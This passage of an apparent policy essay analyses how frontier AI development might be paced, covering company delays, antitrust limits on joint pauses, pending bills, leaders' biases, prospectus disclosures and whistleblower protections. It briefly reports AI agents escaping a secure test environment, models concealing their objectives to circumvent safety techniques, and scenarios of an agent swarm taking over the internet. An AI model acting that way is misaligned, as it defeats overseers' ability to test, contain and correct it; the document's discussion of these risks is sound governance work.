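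| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | Invites outside tests, but the testers can't block anything |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Has hosted a team from METR since October |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve later ones | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
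| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse |

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident caused the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Parekh, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capability researchers, to alignment, security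 and safeguards.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop, in which case the waits would delay the catastrophe by 84 days in total. Even that overstates the delay, because Anthropic can use each model to keep improving the next one during the wait.

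By the same arithmetic, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. His proposed law would therefore do roughly what he says is needed if the waits delayed progress by their full length, but 14-day waits would not. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay doing so unconditionally. Someone who accepts the case for staying in the race can reject that principle, but would still have to explain why Anthropic can't wait longer than 14 days when it has just waited six weeks.

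### Which agreements competition law forbids

Amodei's second step combines two kinds of agreement that American antitrust law treats very differently. Competitors in many industries set safety standards together, and judges usually allow this if the process is fair. An agreement to limit the rate of progress carries much more legal risk.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price fixing and usually limits on output, are illegal "per se", so judges condemn them without hearing any justification. As Felstead points out, a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

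| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They share safety research or set common safety standards | Usually low, if they don't discuss prices or release plans |
| Each hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Significant but defensible |
| They agree to pause together | High, and possibly illegal per se |
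| They all obey a law that requires a pause | Very low |

Courts may not accept safety as a defence. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress had chosen competition and that judges couldn't decide it was bad for a particular industry. A pause that follows a failed test is much narrower than a permanent ban on bidding, and Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the risk is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government didn't.

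A joint pause needs firm commitments, notice to rivals, inspections and penalties, but each of these is also evidence of an agreement between competitors, which antitrust law may prohibit.

Even a public offer to stop carries some risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an invitation to collude that nobody has accepted. It did so in 2006 against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after the company's chief executive told investors on a call the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. A promise to halt if competitors halt is a similar offer, though its purpose is very different. It is safer for companies to make their offers to the government, because requests for legislation are generally protected, even when competitors make them together.

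### The suit and the waiver

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs allege that the leaders' same-day support for Amodei's essay was an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cite the July letter as an earlier stage of the coordination. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

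The suit looks weak on the public facts. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need facts suggesting an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. Several executives' praise for an essay is somewhat stronger evidence than that, but none of them publicly agreed to a particular limit, and the July letter was a request to the government. Still, the suit was filed after only six days, and a company that signed a real agreement to pause would give future plaintiffs a much better case.

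Amodei had expected this problem and, in his September essay, asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start reassuring the public. Both can be right, because the kind of work Altman had in mind, such as admitting evaluators or publishing test methods, requires no waiver, but companies may well need one to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI.

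Washington has shown little interest in granting an antitrust exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some senators tried, but Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The two requests are compatible, though, because an exemption would let companies act during the years it might take to pass and apply a law.

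For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That guidance could come fairly soon, because the Justice Department and the FTC are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). Felstead would like the new guidelines to specify when judges should weigh a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright.

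Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. They can, for example, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer wouldn't bind the states or private plaintiffs, but it would make the plan easier to defend. A company that says antitrust law kept it from coordinating should at least be able to show that it asked the department.

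### Who should set the pace

Sacks has challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. The antitrust plaintiffs agree that any company may do this on its own. The companies have little excuse for avoiding shorter delays, even if they can argue that a long unilateral halt might only change who leads. Anthropic's six-week postponement supports Sacks here, since the company did it without a waiver, a law or a matching promise from OpenAI.

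Karpf objects that executives shouldn't set the pace at all, and he doubts that embedded evaluators can restrain them. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires those supervisors. He argues that AI evaluators will either earn far less than the staff they sit beside and eventually apply for jobs at the company, or depend on funders with a stake in the company. He thinks the arrangement is more like Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron than bank supervision.

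METR's record so far is better than this suggests. In November its evaluators publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how fast the company's research was accelerating, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. But Anthropic made redactions, which METR disclosed, so the company still controls what the public learns. Amodei's November proposals partly answer Karpf, because they would require evaluators by law and let government or licensed testers block a model. Legislators would still have to decide who pays evaluators and how long evaluators must wait before joining a company they have assessed.

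A related charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because a company in the lead benefits if everyone slows down, and an agreement to delay new models could also keep prices up.

But some of Amodei's proposals would be odd choices for a company trying to protect itself. He wants to exempt smaller developers and leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and Mowshowitz quotes him saying that obeying AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". Companies that try to capture their regulators usually want the opposite on state laws and liability. The proposals deserve more trust than the request for an exemption, because legislators can debate a bill in public and change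 it, whereas an exemption would let the companies set the terms of any slowdown.

### An agreement without China

All six companies that signed the White House accord are American. Their lead over Chinese developers appears to be three to seven months, based on public models. If they stopped for longer than that, a company such as Moonshot could overtake them. Anthropic's June standard for a credible pause calls for the participation of companies in several countries.

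Amodei wants to coordinate with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. He welcomes the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House set up with China in September, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei backs three bills to tighten chip controls. The hotline could help both governments respond to an escaped model, but it doesn't limit what anyone builds. The chip controls may also conflict with the effort to coordinate, since China has little reason to accept inspections from a country that is trying to keep it behind. American negotiators might do better to offer access to chips in return for verified limits.

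The AI Futures Project suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with American regulation and seek an international agreement afterwards. This seems right for short delays, which would fit within America's lead over China and give regulators practice at checking compliance. This approach can't justify a halt of several years unless China joins or falls much further behind.

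### What the companies have done since September

The companies have taken some costly steps since they endorsed pacing. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Anthropic delayed its next training run. Each company made these decisions individually, and no two frontier companies are publicly known to have slowed down under a shared agreement.

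The companies continued to compete. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Altman said OpenAI would postpone its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models in November. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in late October, and about a week later the figure was $895.4 billion. A company that expected to stop soon would be unlikely to want commitments that large.

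Anthropic planned in October to do no pacing on its own beyond admitting evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus. A month later it went a little further with the 14-day wait and the six-week delay, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments. Parekh notes that the shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, so investors didn't seem to mind. One morning's trading proves little, but it gives Anthropic less reason to say that a longer delay would hurt its share price.

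None of this has visibly slowed frontier AI development. At the doubled speed METR estimated, Anthropic could make no progress for six weeks of the year and still achieve almost 1.8 times a normal year's progress.

### Where the bills in Congress stand

A law could specify when companies must stop, provide for inspections and penalize violations, all of which voluntary agreements lack. It would also largely remove the antitrust problem. Congress hasn't passed such a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in force.

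- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the regulator block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety standards for companies to meet.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

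The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a law for pacing AI development. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would prevent misuse by customers but wouldn't necessarily stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act also has a Republican backer, though only one.

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats gained ground in the November elections, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in the spring of 2027, they would not apply until the autumn of 2028. That is about a year after the latest date Amodei gave for when a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet.

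## What does a leader who continues still owe?

Until a law or an agreement sets the pace of development, each leader decides alone whether to continue. A leader who continues may reason that rivals would carry on anyway, that this company is more careful than they are, and that it does more good at the frontier than outside it. Nearly all of this depends on the leader's own estimates. A founder may keep a $20 billion fortune and a place in history by continuing, and may lose much of both by halting, so there is reason to ask how far to trust those estimates.

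### How self-interest distorts judgement

Much smaller stakes change what people sincerely believe. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 suit over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages and were rewarded for accurately guessing what a judge had awarded. In 26 pairs, the plaintiffs' guesses exceeded the defendants' by $21,783 on average, although the judge had awarded only $30,560. In the other 23 pairs, the students first listed the weaknesses of their own case, and the gap was only $4,676. Earlier work by the same researchers found that telling people about the bias did not reduce it, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

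Conflicts of interest bias professionals too. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors five ambiguous cases. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. In a second experiment, volunteers advised the buyer or the seller of a firm and then valued it privately. They earned more if their valuation was close to a neutral panel's, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers valued the firm at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's.

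Advisers paid more for a better price were not measurably more biased than those paid a fixed fee, so the role itself seems to have caused most of the bias. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their financial motive, but they would still be judging a company they built. Disclosing the conflict may not help much. Research by Cain, Moore and Loewenstein, summarised in Decision Science News, found that disclosure can even increase bias, partly because advisers then feel justified in exaggerating.

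These experiments involved small rewards and invented cases, so we can't use them to measure how far off a chief executive's estimate is. But even a modest error could change the decision. In the earlier example of three companies, a leader who thinks the company's own risk is 10% when it is 18% would require a halt to provide 3.3 points of relief, when 0.7 would be enough.

### Why the most optimistic leader decides

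Even leaders with no selfish motives would launch dangerous models too often if each could act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine N people who can each take a step that affects everyone. Each person estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is harmful and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

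Suppose five leaders could each launch a model that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 20% chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the five voted and followed the majority, the chance of a launch would be about 6%. Leaders who can't arrange a vote can require a more favorable estimate before they act. In one of the paper's examples, each of four people who could act should do so only if they estimate that the action is better than neutral by at least one standard deviation of the error in their estimates.

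The formula assumes independent errors, but AI leaders read much of the same research. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of a harmful launch would stay at 20%. The leaders are also a skewed group, because most people who thought superintelligence too dangerous to build never founded a company to build it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who judge a project harmful may never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who can will lean towards going ahead.

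The unilateralist's curse is usually less of a concern for a halt than for a launch, because one company's launch can endanger everybody, while a company that halts alone doesn't stop the others. A critic might argue that the curse applies to a unilateral halt too, since that is also one leader acting on a private judgement. This objection is strong mainly when the halt would put a far more reckless rival in the lead.

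The unilateralist's curse also applies when a plan needs everyone's agreement, because one leader can block it. If each of five leaders independently has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a worthwhile joint halt, the halt fails 67% of the time. In 1939, Joliot spoiled the physicists' secrecy plan by refusing to join it. The least worried leader can both launch the dangerous model and prevent the joint halt, so any leader who feels unusually confident has reason to doubt that confidence.

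### What the case for continuing requires

Each premise of the case for continuing brings an obligation with it.

| Premise | What the leader therefore owes |
|---|---|
| The company would stop if the danger became too great | A public statement, made in advance, of the evidence that would make it stop |
| The leader is right that this company is safer than its rivals | Judges of that evidence who have no financial stake |
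| A frontier company can inform the public and governments | The same account of the danger for the public, investors and lawmakers |
| Rivals would carry on if this company stopped alone | Support for rules that bind all of them, including this company |
| Careful people inside the company make its AI safer | Protection for staff who warn |

Writing down a stopping condition, rather like listing the weaknesses of one's own case, makes leaders imagine being wrong before a particular release is at stake. Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe safe AI was impossible includes no such condition. OpenAI's safety framework has one, but the threshold is very high.

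The wording of a condition for stopping matters as much as having one. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus describes models getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". If that happened, a promise to stop when tests reveal dangerous goals would become weaker as the models became more dangerous. It would be safer to promise to stop when evaluators can no longer rule out such goals, even if no model has failed a test.

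A fixed condition can turn out to be wrong, and Anthropic has already found some of its own rules badly designed. That is a good reason to let someone other than the leader waive the condition, provided the reasons are made public. Anthropic's trustees, whom the company describes as "financially disinterested", come closest to being suitable judges. But the advisers on a fixed fee had nothing to gain either, and they still favoured the side they worked for. Judges would be more trustworthy if they answered to a regulator rather than to the company, whatever shares they own.

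### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 was unusually frank by Wall Street's standards. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. If that is right, SpaceX's earlier prospectus did not go as far, although Musk has also publicly given odds of human extinction.

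The table sets phrases from the prospectus, as these reports quote them, beside what Anthropic's people have said elsewhere.

| Subject | In the prospectus | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Without enough safeguards, advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Hubinger: above 10% within a decade |
| Loss of control | Systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Amodei: a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months |
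| Alignment | The ability to measure it may decline | Hubinger: no plan yet for a superintelligence |
| Pace | Capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than safety measures | Amodei: "We need to slow down" |

Investors therefore learned what might go wrong, and that people "within our organization" worry about it. But Ortutay, Mills and Nolan don't mention the prospectus giving any probability, and much of the language they quote from it concerns harm to Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks it plays down the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

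American securities law requires companies to describe the material risks of an investment, but it doesn't require executives to publish their own estimates of extinction risk. The wording may well satisfy the law, but it is a poor way to prepare for a halt, because investors who haven't heard that the company might stop will feel cheated if it does. A promise to stop belongs in the prospectus, since keeping it could cost shareholders most of their money. Amodei's statement that Anthropic "would stop" if it changed its mind about safety appeared on 30 November, twelve days after the company had priced its shares.

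Anthropic also sought to reassure the public. It responded to Coxon's resignation by pointing to its testing and its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But that policy does not specifically require the company to delay in a close race, the situation Coxon was warning about.

### Money for and against regulation

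A leader who says that rivals make stopping pointless should want a law that stops the rivals. Amodei's record on this is fairly good. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory outside tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. He says Anthropic helped pass disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. In 2024, Anthropic was more hesitant about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed. It asked for amendments and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Musk supported it.

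Executives have also funded opposing sides in elections through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections.

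The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so his loss was hardly a defeat for regulation.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife promised $50 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to Yildirim (2026), *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. By 1 October he had told staff he had no plans to give the second half (Stan (2026), *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes his decision to pressure from OpenAI's employees. Later that month, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

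Brockman was spending his own money, and OpenAI as a company has called for common standards. A person could also oppose a patchwork of state laws in good faith while supporting a strong federal law. But Leading the Future campaigns against candidates who want stricter rules. An executive who funds that can't also argue that the company has to race because nobody restrains its competitors.

On the other side, Amodei gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has given $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it influences elections (Anthropic, 2026). This is real support for regulation, but it amounts to about one dollar for every $20,000 that Anthropic had committed by late October to spend on computing power.

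A leader's objections to any particular bill deserve somewhat less weight because self-interest may bias them. Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which medical and financial professionals showed a similar bias when judging conflict-of-interest rules for their own field. The best sign of sincerity is support for a rule that would have delayed one of the company's own products.

### Staff who warn

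Outsiders depend on employees to learn whether a company is keeping its word. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the equity provision, although his signature was on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise and said it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

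Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, though without threatening equity. One of its co-founders said in July 2024 that the company was removing them and wouldn't enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared were legal. They asked companies for four things:

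- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- freedom to criticise in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

California's SB 53 grants part of this. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter. But the law covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, and it protects only reports made to managers, certain colleagues or the authorities. It would probably not have protected Coxon, who worked on pretraining and addressed the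 public. The European Union's AI Office opened its own anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. A company that wants credit for having careful staff could extend SB 53's protection to all its employees by contract.

The unilateralist's curse seems to be a weak objection to most whistleblowing, even though among thousands of employees somebody will always be alarmed. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and suggest that outsiders might deserve a vote on such a leak, although most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against it. Other people can also examine the evidence behind a warning and reject it, whereas they can't recall a model that has already escaped. Information that is dangerous in itself, such as the design of a weapon, is an exception, and an employee should take it to the authorities and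 not to the press.

### When a leader should resign

If the board or the owners won't let a leader meet these duties, the leader loses the justification for continuing and should try to halt the product, resigning if that fails. A chief executive who resigns first hands the office to a successor chosen by the people who refused. Calling a board vote on a halt makes the directors take responsibility for the decision, and if they respond by dismissing the chief executive, the public has a reason to ask why. A leader should resign at once only if keeping the job means deceiving the public or regulators about the danger.

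Before that point, discomfort is not enough reason to leave. If a leader lowers the risk by staying, leaving would put a clear conscience ahead of other people's lives. But the evidence on self-interest suggests that leaders will too readily believe they are lowering the risk by staying.

An employee who resigns mostly withdraws labour that the company can replace, so the effect depends on what the employee says afterwards. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and governments and newspapers listened. A chief executive who left for the same reason would get at least as much attention and would alarm investors, but would give up the power to withhold a release or stop a training run.

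What leaders do after resigning can undermine the message of their resignation. Amodei left OpenAI over safety and founded a competitor, Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence the following month. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned the same week Sutskever left, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. They may each have made the right choice, but OpenAI carried on and its competitors gained people. A leader who resigns because they think it is too early for anyone to build such systems has to avoid building them elsewhere.

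The value of resigning also depends on how much control the leader has over the company. Musk and Zuckerberg control their companies, so they have no reason to resign in protest when they could order a halt. Hassabis answers to Alphabet and is closer to an employee with a very large audience. If Amodei alone left Anthropic, his co-founders could still control the general shareholder vote. Mowshowitz expects the Long-Term Benefit Trust to run the company once enough founders have gone. A joint resignation could therefore leave the decision to people without shares, who might still choose to continue.
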